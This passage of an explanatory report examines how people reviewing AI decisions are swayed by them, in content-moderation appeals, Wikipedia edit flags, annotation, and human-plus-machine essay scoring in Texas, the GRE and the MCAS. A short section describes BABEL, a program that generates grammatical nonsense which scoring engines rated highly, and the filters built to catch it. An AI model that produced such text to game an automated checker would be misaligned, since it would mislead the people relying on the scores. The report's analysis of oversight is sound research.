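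Participants had to explain at least three of their answers in each set. Where they explained an answer, seeing the AI's prediction did not detectably raise their agreement with it. But they chose which answers to explain, and tended to choose the ones they were confident about, which the AI's prediction may have been less likely to change. They also changed their minds more often on tweets they explained, which suggests that explaining helped. A platform could test whether explaining reduces the AI's influence by requiring reasons on randomly chosen posts.

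### Checking an AI's work when the answer is known

Researchers have also studied annotation, in which people label data for research or for training a model. It resembles moderation, but annotators don't decide whether a real person's post stays up. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors in the figures, and experts had already established the correct values.

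Workers caught 82 per cent of errors in which the digits were wrong, and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply the definitions supplied with the task. This is a bad sign for moderation, where many mistakes are of this last kind. In the hate speech simulation, an average of 38 per cent of the tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but not hateful, because they used profane or aggressive language without targeting a protected group. A moderator has to apply the definition of hate speech to see that the classifier was wrong about these tweets.

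In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other half did, both wrong and right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A platform that makes moderators justify reinstating a post in writing, but not upholding its removal, might similarly discourage both deserved and undeserved reinstatements. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more of its errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Everyone saw the AI's figure from the start, so the study didn't test whether an independent first answer would have helped.

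### When agreement looks like accuracy

Two careful moderators can disagree about whether a joke targets a protected group, and seeing a classifier's label can sway their decisions. If a platform tests its classifier against decisions by moderators who saw its labels, the classifier will look more accurate than it is.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in an annotation experiment. In the main part, crowd workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some saw tags suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

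The overlap between the crowd's tags and GPT-4's was 40 per cent when the workers saw no suggestions from GPT-4, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they did. The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 tags against each set of crowd tags, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd and 0.79 against a crowd that had seen its suggestions.

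Adding reviewers doesn't solve this problem if they all see the same suggestions. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, those tags had a 38 per cent overlap with the tags that all five people chose, compared with 8 per cent without suggestions. A manager might take such unanimity as a sign of quality. The suggestions also made the workers more confident but no faster, though they spent some of their time rating the suggestions.

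In the experiment, the model's suggestions changed people's labels, which made those labels useless for grading the model. The labels people chose without suggestions were not necessarily better, because people often disagreed on this task and the suggestions may have reminded them of themes they had overlooked.

A platform can get a fairer comparison by having two people judge each sampled post blind. If they disagree with each other on 20 per cent of posts, and the AI also disagrees with each of them on 20 per cent, the disagreement isn't evidence that the AI is worse than a person. Even when people judge blind, their agreement with the AI can mislead if both make the same mistakes. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared how 1,854 American adults and six reasoning models judged which of two posts was more likely to break a content policy. People and models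 responded similarly to hard cases, though this doesn't establish that they got the same ones wrong.

### Flags on Wikipedia

The best evidence on real moderation comes from Wikipedia, where ordinary editors check recent changes and undo bad ones. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied an optional tool called RCFilters on 23 language editions. A model scores every edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging, and the tool puts a coloured flag beside edits that score above certain thresholds. Edits just above a threshold are almost the same as those just below it, so if people undo many more of the edits just above it, the flag is probably the reason.

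| Flag | Edits undone, just below the threshold | Edits undone, just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | about 6% | about 17% |
| Likely damaging | about 25% | about 47% |
| Very likely damaging | about 73% | about 80% |

These are modelled figures for the English edition. The last row is the least reliable, because bots on some editions undo edits above that threshold.

The jumps are large, but they don't show how much the flags changed anyone's judgment, because a flag affects which edits people open as well as what they expect to find. An edit that nobody opens stays in place, so the number of edits undone could double simply because people opened more of the bad ones.

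TeBlunthuis and colleagues treated a decision to undo an edit as a likely mistake if a third editor restored the edit. For unregistered users' edits near the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag reduced the share of undone edits that were restored from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent, which they take as evidence that flags reduce unfair decisions. But the flag also raised the share of these users' edits that were undone from 33.5 to 50.2 per cent. The number of edits undone and then restored therefore rose from about 10 per 1,000 (335 × 0.0308) to about 14 (502 × 0.0281), so unregistered users were more likely to have an edit mistakenly undone, even though each decision to undo one was slightly less likely to be a mistake. This measure also misses mistakes that nobody noticed, and the third editor may have seen the flag too.

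Flags reduced the disparity between unregistered and registered users. Just below the same threshold, people undid 33.5 per cent of edits by unregistered users and 15.5 per cent of those by registered users. Just above it, they undid 50.2 and 44.5 per cent. The gap shrank mainly because people became less lenient towards registered users. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, however, the flag widened the gap between registered users with a profile page and those without one, who are often newcomers. It raised the share of edits undone from 4.0 to 7.4 per cent for users with a page, and from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent for users without one.

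### A thousand appeals

In this example, which uses invented figures, 1,000 users appeal against automated removals, and a panel of policy experts would find 150 of the removals wrongful. A blind reviewer, who judges each post without knowing the classifier's decision, recognises 80 per cent of the wrongful removals but reinstates 10 per cent of the 850 posts that were rightly removed. A reviewer who sees the classifier's decision is pulled towards it, so she recognises only 60 per cent of the wrongful removals but reinstates only 4 per cent of the rightly removed posts.

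| Procedure | Wrongful removals missed | Mistaken reinstatements | All errors | Removals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold every removal | 150 | 0 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer sees the label | 60 | 34 | 94 | 876 |
| Blind reviewer | 30 | 85 | 115 | 795 |
| Blind reviewer, with a second blind reviewer for disagreements | 54 | about 9 | about 63 | about 896 |

The reviewer who sees the label makes fewer errors in total but misses twice as many wrongful removals. The blind reviewer does better if missing a wrongful removal is more than 1.7 times as bad as mistakenly reinstating a post (51 more mistaken reinstatements divided by 30 fewer misses). She would also make fewer errors in total if more than about 23 per cent of the appealed removals were wrongful.

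If a platform graded its reviewers by how often they agreed with the classifier, the reviewer who sees the label would score 8 points higher, although she is only 2 points more accurate. A reviewer who upheld every removal without reading the posts would get the highest grade.

The last row shows the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second blind reviewer reads the 205 posts on which the first disagreed with the classifier and makes the final decision. This produces fewer errors of both kinds than showing one reviewer the label, but requires 205 extra readings. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If they find the same posts confusing, the gain will be smaller.

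A blind reviewer's count also needs correcting before the platform uses it to measure the classifier's errors. She would reinstate 20.5 per cent of the posts, which overstates the true 15 per cent of wrongful removals, while the reviewer who sees the label would reinstate 12.4 per cent. If the platform knows the blind reviewer's two rates, it can recover the true share:

(0.205 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.15

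A platform can learn its error rates only from posts that experts have judged without seeing the algorithm's label. Where the experts can't agree, the platform should report the range of their answers instead of a single error rate.

### What European law requires of an appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform about its moderation decisions, including decisions to leave a post up. Article 20(6), as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

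Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the requirement doesn't oblige a person to look at every complaint. Supervision can be a higher-level role, and Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, calls for human review of complaint-handling *systems*. They also doubt that reviewing every complaint would do much good. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and overworked moderators would probably rubber-stamp the software's decisions. They would rather have experts examine representative samples and keep thorough individual review for serious cases, such as the loss of an account.

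The article's wording gives some support to the opposite view because it concerns the decisions on complaints. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* includes a parliamentary question about how the European Commission enforces the provision, which it describes as a prohibition on deciding complaints solely by automated means. This shows how some members interpret the law, but it doesn't establish that their interpretation is correct.

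On either reading, Article 20(6) doesn't expressly require the reviewer to judge the post independently. It doesn't specify what she may see, so its wording doesn't stop a platform from showing her the classifier's verdict before the post. Whether a quick click on "uphold" counts as meaningful human involvement is a wider legal question. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified body independent of the platform, though that body still knows what the platform decided (Jahangir, 2025, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act*).

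### Showing reasons and hiding the verdict

A reviewer who sees only the post may miss what the classifier detected, such as a coded slur or a link to a known scam. Knowing why the classifier flagged a post can also help a reviewer spot a mistake at once, such as a news report flagged because it contained a terrorist group's slogan. Griffin and Stallman want reviewers to know what triggered a flag so that they can catch such mistakes and give feedback that can improve the system.

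Some experimental evidence supports showing people the AI's written explanation, though it comes from law-school admission questions. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the explanation were right 72.5 per cent of the time, much more often than the AI alone or people who saw only its answer. Even when the AI was wrong, those who saw the explanation got the right answer nearly half the time. *From Text to Trust* (2025), by contrast, found that analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending, whether the analysis appeared all at once or in sequence.

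A tool can show its reasons without showing its verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), members of the public checked AI output against science articles, using explanations that recommended a decision. The paper suggests that future explanations might instead present evidence, or a case for and against, which could reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it. This may be hard in moderation, because highlighting one phrase in a post gives the reviewer a rough idea of the classifier's verdict.

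A platform could instead show the classifier's reasons later. The reviewer of an appeal would first judge the post on its own, then read the user's complaint and the classifier's reasons, and record whether she had changed her mind. This gives the platform an independent judgment to measure the classifier against, and still lets the reviewer consider anything she missed. But the experiments on confirming or changing an AI's verdict suggest that she may abandon some correct first judgments after reading the reasons, so the platform should send any decision she changes to another reviewer, at least for a trial period.

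## Scoring essays twice, once by a person and once by a machine

Like a content moderator, an essay marker never learns from later events whether a decision was right. Large testing programmes try to make up for this by double-scoring. A person and a machine each mark the same essay without using the other's mark, and a rule chosen in advance turns the two marks into one result.

Texas has published unusually full details of how it keeps human and machine scoring separate. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report by Cambium, which makes the state's scoring engine, covers 9.7 million written answers from the reading tests in STAAR, the state's yearly school exams. The engine marked nearly all of them, and human readers also marked about 28 per cent without receiving the engine's marks, so the state could compare two separate judgments. Answers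 that the software found unusual went to a pool of expert readers. This may have hinted to them that something looked odd, but it didn't reveal the engine's mark.

### How an engine learns to mark

A conventional scoring engine is built from human marks. For STAAR, Texas collected 3,000 answers that people had scored twice, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Software measures features of each answer, such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning, and finds the combination that best predicts the human marks. Shortly after the April 2024 tests, Cambium refitted its models to new human marks for that year's answers. It also fitted a model to predict whether the engine's mark for an answer would match the human one, and sent the answers with the lowest confidence to readers.

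ETS, the non-profit organisation that produces the GRE (a test for applicants to graduate school) and the TOEFL (a test of English), also starts with human scores. According to its *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024), people score a set of answers, and ETS then builds an engine to replicate their scoring.

This limits how independent the machine can be. Hiding the engine's mark prevents a reader from anchoring on it, but the engine has already learned the habits that readers share. If readers tend to overrate long essays, the engine probably will too, and the two marks will agree on a long essay with little content. The engine is much less likely to repeat a tired reader's mistake on one essay, so comparing the two marks is better at revealing individual lapses than mistakes most readers make.

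Texas officials stress that their engine isn't generative AI like ChatGPT. A language model can mark essays from written instructions, without training on marked answers to the same question. Used this way, it may reproduce fewer of the human readers' habits, but a testing body can't assume that it will match the readers' marks as closely as a purpose-built engine does.

### From two marks to one

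A testing body can use the machine's mark to check the human one without counting it in the result. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe how the GRE does this with an engine called e-rater. If the human mark and e-rater's mark are close, the human mark stands. If they aren't, a second person reads the essay, and the result is the average of the two human marks.

The testing body can average the human and machine marks when they are close and bring in a second reader when they aren't. Or it can let the machine mark alone and have people read a sample of the essays to check its marking.

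If the threshold is 0.5 on the GRE's scale of 0 to 6, a gap of 0.5 or more brings in a second reader.

| Marks | Machine as a check | Machine averaged in | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 4, machine 3.6 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Human 4, machine 3.2, second reader 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The first essay's marks differ by 0.4, so one reading is enough. The second essay's marks differ by 0.8, so both double-scoring rules discard the machine's mark. With a threshold of one point, the check rule would have kept the human's 4, and averaging would have given 3.6. A lower threshold catches more of the readers' mistakes but requires more readings.

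Averaging the two marks can make the result more accurate because their separate errors partly cancel out. The check rule forgoes most of that benefit but limits the damage from a poor engine. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), ETS researchers introduced a bias to imitate an engine trained on weaker candidates. Under the check rule, the bias increased the need for further readings by 5 to 8 per cent. If the machine had been marking alone, the bias would have directly affected candidates' results.

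The same protection matters when an engine scores some groups differently from human readers. On an earlier version of the GRE, e-rater and human readers gave noticeably different average marks to essays from certain demographic groups. ETS found that the check rule prevented harm to candidates' scores. A later analysis suggested that the gaps arose partly because readers seemed to follow conditional rules, such as capping the mark for one serious fault however good the rest of the essay is, while e-rater adds up weighted features.

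But the check rule doesn't guarantee this protection, because the machine influences which human marks get a second reading. Suppose a group's essays all deserve a 4, first readers give 3 or 5 equally often, and second readers give 4 on average. If the machine gives 4, every essay gets a second reading, and the results average 4. If the machine gives 3.4, the 3s stand because they are close to its mark, while the 5s go to a second reader and come down to 4.5 on average. The group's average result falls to 3.75, even though the machine's marks aren't included in it.

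### Which tests use which rule

PowerScore, a test-preparation company, says ETS began using e-rater as a check on the GRE in 2008, with a threshold of 0.5. The check was still in use when Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for averaging e-rater's mark into the score. They compared six ways of calculating the score on six samples of essays. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* says the GRE does average the marks, and adds a second reader when the first two marks don't closely agree. This fits the change Breyer and colleagues designed, so it is probably the more current account, but PrepScholar is also a test-preparation company and doesn't run the test.

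The TOEFL has moved further towards machine scoring. According to a fact sheet from AMIDEAST, an education organisation, people and an engine both used to score its writing section. For the version introduced in 2026, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* says that ETS's AI engine does the scoring and human raters supply the ratings that train it. TOEFL Resources, a commentator's blog, quotes another ETS document saying that AI does most of the scoring and people review a sample. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* tells applicants that both people and an engine evaluate their answers. These accounts are compatible if people read only some of the answers.

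The GMAT, a business school admissions test, became the first large-scale test to use automated essay scoring in 1999, according to *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric™ Essay Scoring System*. It averaged the machine's mark with a human reader's. If the two marks differed by more than one point, another human reader resolved the difference, as *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment* explains. The GMAT's owner dropped the essay in 2023 and introduced a separate writing test in July 2024, according to Manhattan Review's *GMAC Business Writing*.

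In Texas, the machine's mark is final unless the answer goes to a person. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) commits the state to sending at least 25 per cent of answers to human readers. About 10 per cent are chosen at random, and the rest because the engine's confidence was low or the answer looked unusual. The human mark then replaces the engine's. For an essay, the state adds two readers' marks together if they are within one point of each other, and otherwise doubles an expert's mark. Answers in Spanish go only to people. The state will need to replace or adapt this process soon, because three shorter tests are due to replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026).

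Massachusetts uses two designs for scoring essays on its MCAS exam. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a machine scores the essays in grades 3 to 8, and people also score 10 per cent of them. In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score.

The main reason to use fewer readers is to save money. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports an agency spokesperson's estimate that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. New Jersey has also been moving away from having both a person and a machine score every piece of writing, according to Government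 Technology.

### What high agreement shows

Testing bodies usually judge an engine by how closely its marks match human ones. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays on which the two marks are identical. It treats a gap of one point and a gap of five as equally bad, so testers also use quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared gap between the two marks) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

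The chance figure is the gap that would result from pairing each human mark with the machine's mark for a randomly chosen essay. Kappa is 1 if all the marks match and about 0 if they match no better than chance. Kappa squares the gaps, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one.

Kappa can be high even when two sets of marks often differ. Texas marks essays separately for ideas, from 0 to 6, and for language conventions, from 0 to 4. In a random sample of 31,955 responses to the grade 4 essay in 2024, the engine's kappa with human readers for ideas was 0.87. The two marks were identical for only 49.3 per cent of the essays, one point apart for 40.1 per cent, and at least two points apart for the rest. The marks varied so widely that pairing them at random would have given a mean squared gap of about 7.2. A kappa of 0.87 means the actual mean squared gap was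 13 per cent of that, or about 0.93, which is a typical disagreement of nearly one point.

The engine can also match a reader more closely than another reader does. In Texas, two readers each mark an essay's ideas from 0 to 3, and the state then adds their marks together. The two readers' separate marks were identical 59.6 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The engine combines two models. The one fitted to first readers' marks matched those readers 60.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, and the one fitted to second readers' marks matched those readers 66.3 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.79.

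This doesn't show that the engine marks better than people. A reader's mark depends partly on what most readers would give the essay and partly on that reader's own quirks, which differ from other readers' and so lower their agreement. An engine that reproduced only the common view would have no quirks of its own, so its kappa with each reader could reach about √0.73, or 0.85. This could happen even if the common view were wrong, for instance because most readers gave too much credit for length.

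Agreement is therefore evidence that an engine can stand in for human readers. Checking the marks' validity, or whether they measure good writing, requires evidence from outside the scoring system, such as how candidates write on later courses.

Cambium's tests of its engine have the same limit. For essays, Cambium required human and machine marks to agree with a kappa of at least 0.7 and to differ on average by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. Every essay question passed in the random sample, including for Black, Latino, white and economically disadvantaged pupils and those still learning English. But if human readers undervalued the writing of one of these groups, an engine that copied their marks would also pass.

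Some essays are also harder to mark than the overall figures suggest. Among the grade 4 essays on which the engine had low confidence, exact agreement on ideas fell to 34.9 per cent and kappa to 0.51. Kappa fell partly because these essays' marks were less spread out, which reduces the gap between two marks expected by chance. But human readers also agreed with each other less often, on 51.4 per cent of these essays compared with 59.6 per cent in the random sample. Sending low-confidence essays to human readers is sensible, but their marks on these essays are less reliable than usual.

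### Nonsense that scores well

An engine that rewards features common in good essays may give a high score to a meaningless one. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, demonstrated this in 2014 with BABEL, a program he developed with students. It turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words, and e-rater gave BABEL's essays high marks in an ETS practice service. ETS researchers later developed a filter to detect them.

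The testers' other defence is that a person also reads each essay in the real exam. PrepScholar makes this point about off-topic GRE essays. If e-rater gives an essay 6 and a reader gives it 1, a second person reads it and e-rater's mark no longer counts. This defence is good for a test in which a person reads every essay, but much weaker for one in which the machine marks most essays alone.

Texas's engine sends answers with unfamiliar vocabulary to expert readers. The experts gave nearly all of these answers a zero, so the filter seems good at finding gibberish, and it might also catch BABEL's rare words. A fluent but meaningless essay written in ordinary words would reach a human reader only if the engine's score had low confidence or the essay fell in the random sample.

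### The teacher in Lowell

In the summer of 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared pupils' MCAS essays with their preliminary scores and noticed that some of the scores didn't fit. The teacher told the principal and district leaders in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. She thought the third essay, which had received 0 out of 7, deserved a 6.

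The district's report reached the state during the annual period when schools can question preliminary results. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a technical issue caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The state described this as one or two students in each of 145 affected districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

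People had been scoring 10 per cent of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores among roughly 75,000 essays. That is too few to change the overall agreement noticeably, since even an engine that is working properly disagrees with readers on many essays. In Texas, the engine and the readers were at least two points apart on more than a tenth of the grade 4 essays. To find a rare fault, an organisation needs to look at the largest individual disagreements as well as the averages.

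Even when a sample reveals a problem, it also leaves most individual errors uncorrected. Under the grade 10 rule, every essay has a human score, so a machine's 0 beside a person's 6 would have been obvious. A grade school essay outside the sample had only the machine's score, and only people who knew the pupil's work were likely to notice a mistake.

### What rescoring in Texas can and can't show

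Texas schools can ask for a person to rescore a test. They pay $50 if the score doesn't change and nothing if it does. Schools made 64,489 requests for reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, according to a Texas Tribune report carried by KSAT. More than 13,300 scores went up, or about 21 per cent of the requests. In Dallas, scores went up on 34 per cent of more than 5,100 tests.

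Rescoring would raise many marks even if the engine had no fault, though critics treat such figures as evidence against it. A review can raise a score but not lower it, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). On the grade 4 essay, two human readers gave different marks for ideas in about 40 per cent of cases, and neither reader was harsher on average. A second reader would therefore give a higher mark about 20 per cent of the time. Schools also choose which tests to send, and they have good reason to pick those that look undermarked.

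Human readers, rather than the engine, had given the first mark in 42 per cent of the cases in which the score went up, although they mark only about a quarter of answers. They receive the answers that are hardest to mark, so this doesn't show that they are less accurate than the engine. A fair comparison would need the number of rescoring requests for human first marks and for the engine's.

Since December 2025, the state has also rescored essays automatically, at no charge, when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). In Northside, a large San Antonio district, this affected 23 per cent of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). The policy gives pupils the benefit of the doubt when one point could change their level. But if a rescore can only help, it also raises the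 pass rate without any change in the quality of the writing. For example, if 1,000 pupils were one point short of a level and a second reading would raise 200 of their marks and lower another 200, 200 pupils would move up a level and the lower marks would be ignored.

The less worrying figure is that scores changed on fewer than 0.5 per cent of all written answers on the reading tests. It is no better as an error rate, because it counts the score as correct on every answer that nobody reread. The random tenth of answers that people mark without seeing the engine's score gives a much fairer estimate.

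Even the random sample misses the essays that the software scores zero without sending them to a reader. In spring 2024, this happened to about one essay in ten, mostly because the essay had eight words or fewer or because at least 80 per cent of it matched the test's own text. Many of these zeros are surely right. But when zeros spiked in the first computer-marked round, in December 2023, officials attributed the spike to causes such as the number of pupils retaking the exam. Blind human marking of a few hundred automatic zeros would test whether the software also gives zeros to essays that deserve a mark.

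## Markers who see an AI mark before giving their own

Double-scoring keeps the human and machine marks apart until a rule combines them. Some newer marking tools, built on language models, instead show a teacher a suggested mark to approve or change. Examiners call a second marking "seen" if the second marker knows the first mark, and "unseen" if she doesn't. A teacher who approves an AI's mark is doing seen second marking.

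### When the suggested mark is plainly wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek school teachers an exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the answer's five parts were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The experiment also randomly attributed the 5 to an AI system or to a colleague.

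When teachers were shown a mark of 5 that was too harsh, their final marks were on average 22 per cent further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given the 5 (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). When the 5 was too generous, the AI label made no detectable difference.

The label's effect must be modest, hardly more than half a mark out of 10. If no teacher had corrected the AI's harsh 5, the gap would have been 3 marks for that 5 and about 2.5 for the colleague's.

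The AI's mistakes influenced teachers even though they rated it as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most said they didn't want to use it. But in the harsh version, they seem to have taken strictness as a sign of rigour. Their ratings of the marker's ability and responsibility accounted for over half of the label's effect, though this is weaker evidence than the main result because researchers can't randomise what a teacher thinks of a marker.

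The experiment shows that an AI label can make an overly harsh mark harder to correct. Because every teacher saw the 5 before giving a mark, it doesn't show how much seeing a mark from any source shifts a teacher's own, or whether marking first would have helped.

### Seen marking makes agreement look better

Teachers who saw a wrong mark from a colleague also gave marks some distance from the fair one, so AI is unlikely to be the whole problem. Showing the second marker the first mark also inflates agreement, as GPT-4's suggestions did in the annotation experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. If the second reader of each Texas essay had seen the first reader's mark and moved 30 per cent of the way towards it, the kappa between them would have risen from 0.73 to about 0.86 (ignoring rounding to whole marks), even though neither would have read the essays any better.

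The same caution applies to studies that count how often people accept an AI's marks. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), tutors checked an AI's marks and comments on 277 answers to practice exercises in numerical computing. They kept the AI's score 66 per cent of the time, but the paper has no unaided marks for comparison.

Markers' opinions of an AI tool cannot replace the marks they would give without seeing its suggestions. The 12 instructors and teaching assistants who tried the tool in *CoGrader* (2025) on project reports found its suggested grades efficient and generally reliable.

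### Marking first and then seeing the AI's mark

In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested a human-first workflow on 50 English essays by Chinese high-school pupils, marked out of 20. Ten trainee teachers with no marking experience and five experienced teachers first marked all the essays alone. The teachers then saw a language model's marks, its confidence in each mark and its written explanations, and could revise their own marks.

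The table shows how closely each group's marks agreed with the essays' original marks from experienced teachers:

| | Kappa, marking alone | Kappa, after seeing the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI alone | 0.73 | – |

The trainees improved a good deal but still agreed with the original marks less than the AI did, so a school would have done better to use the AI's marks than to have trainees revise their own this way. The experienced teachers ended slightly ahead of the AI. Their improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the p-value matches a test that treats the five teachers before and after as two separate groups. Comparing each teacher's earlier and later marks might have given a clearer answer.

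Nobody marked the essays twice without the AI, so part of the gain may come from marking them a second time. The AI was trained on teachers' marks from the same exams, so it may have passed on those teachers' habits. The experienced teachers' marks became more alike, but this would happen whenever several people move towards the same number. These teachers reported that the AI saved time, but they had already read every essay by the time they used it.

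Xiao and colleagues don't report how far people moved when the AI's mark was wrong, but they suggest further experiments on the risk of misleading advice. For essays on which the AI had little confidence, they report a kappa of 0.68 for experienced teachers, 0.57 for trainees and 0.55 for the AI. These essays are hard for everyone, but an experienced teacher's own mark seems especially useful on them.

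No published marking experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have randomly assigned markers to see the AI's mark before or after giving their own. None of the markers in Xiao and colleagues' study saw the AI's mark first, whereas all of those in Goulas and colleagues' study did. Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of order, because the markers, the tasks and the quality of the AI's marks also differed.

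Two registered experiments were designed to compare marking with and without AI help. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, teachers grade short examples with no suggestion, with an AI grade, or with the same grade plus some context and a brief rationale. *Teacher Biases and AI* has teachers mark one real script and varies the pupil's name to test whether access to AI reduces or increases name-based bias. Both could measure how much an AI changes marks, but neither includes a group that marks first and then sees the suggestion.

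### Which scripts are most at risk

The harm from seeing a suggested mark depends on the mistakes the AI tends to make. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports testing three leading AI systems on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems gave the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time. On average, every system gave several points less to essays that a person had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to essays marked at 50. Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, because an unusually high first mark is partly luck.

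Together with the Greek results, this suggests that algorithm-first marking could hurt strong students most. The AI is likely to mark their work too harshly, and harsh AI marks are the ones teachers were slower to correct. This inference draws on two very different tasks, though, since the Greek teachers had a checklist and university examiners don't.

Other models mark too high. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave twelfth-grade essays an average of 4.68 marks more than human markers did, on a scale of 0 to 27. An exam board could correct this by subtracting a fixed number of marks only if the error were the same for every script.

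### One script in two orders

Suppose an AI gives a script 14 out of 20, and an examiner who hasn't seen that mark would give it 18. If she marks first and then moves 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's mark (a weight of advice of 0.3), her final mark is 18 − 0.3 × 4 = 16.8.

If she sees the 14 first, the weight is harder to choose. People shown an algorithm's answer at the start have moved only slightly towards it in some experiments and a long way in others. The table uses assumed weights of 0.15 and 0.6 to cover both cases, and compares each result with the mark a panel of senior examiners might give.

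| Procedure | Weight on the AI's mark | Final mark | Error if the panel gives 18 | Error if the panel gives 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner alone | 0 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Examiner marks first, then revises | 0.3 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Examiner sees the AI's mark first, weak pull | 0.15 | 17.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Examiner sees the AI's mark first, strong pull | 0.6 | 15.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Plain average of two separate marks | 0.5 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
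| AI alone | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

As with the break-even rule, the better order depends on how often the AI is nearer the truth.

The order also affects which scripts get a second reading. Suppose the board sends a script to a second examiner whenever the human and AI marks differ by more than two. If the first examiner marks alone, the gap is 4 and the script is sent. If she sees the AI's 14 first and it strongly influences her mark, the gap is only 1.6, so the script isn't sent and the board never learns of the disagreement.

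### Suggested marks, highlighted evidence and drafted feedback

An AI can help a marker without suggesting a mark, for example by highlighting passages that bear on each criterion or drafting comments for the student. None of the experiments described here compared how strongly these kinds of help influence the mark, so any ranking of them rests mostly on reasoning.

A suggested mark probably influences markers most, because it is already on the scale they have to use. Drafted feedback may influence them nearly as much. A comment such as "clear structure, but little evidence for the main claim" implies a middling mark, and a marker who wants to give a high one has to rewrite it. In *PyEvalAI*, when tutors kept the AI's score, they also kept its comments 88 per cent of the time, and when they changed the score, they also changed the comments 75 per cent of the time. This suggests that the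 mark and the comments were hard to separate.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a case study in a university course, found that a language model and teaching assistants often disagreed about marks, but that the assistants found its feedback potentially useful for work with major errors. A tool could wait until the assistant had entered a mark and then draft comments to fit it, which would save the assistant some writing without influencing the mark.

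Highlighted evidence is the best candidate for showing to markers before they give their own mark, provided the tool highlights strengths as well as weaknesses. If it highlights only mistakes, markers can infer a low mark from the amount of highlighting. Even balanced highlighting directs a marker's attention, so she may miss a good point that the AI has missed.

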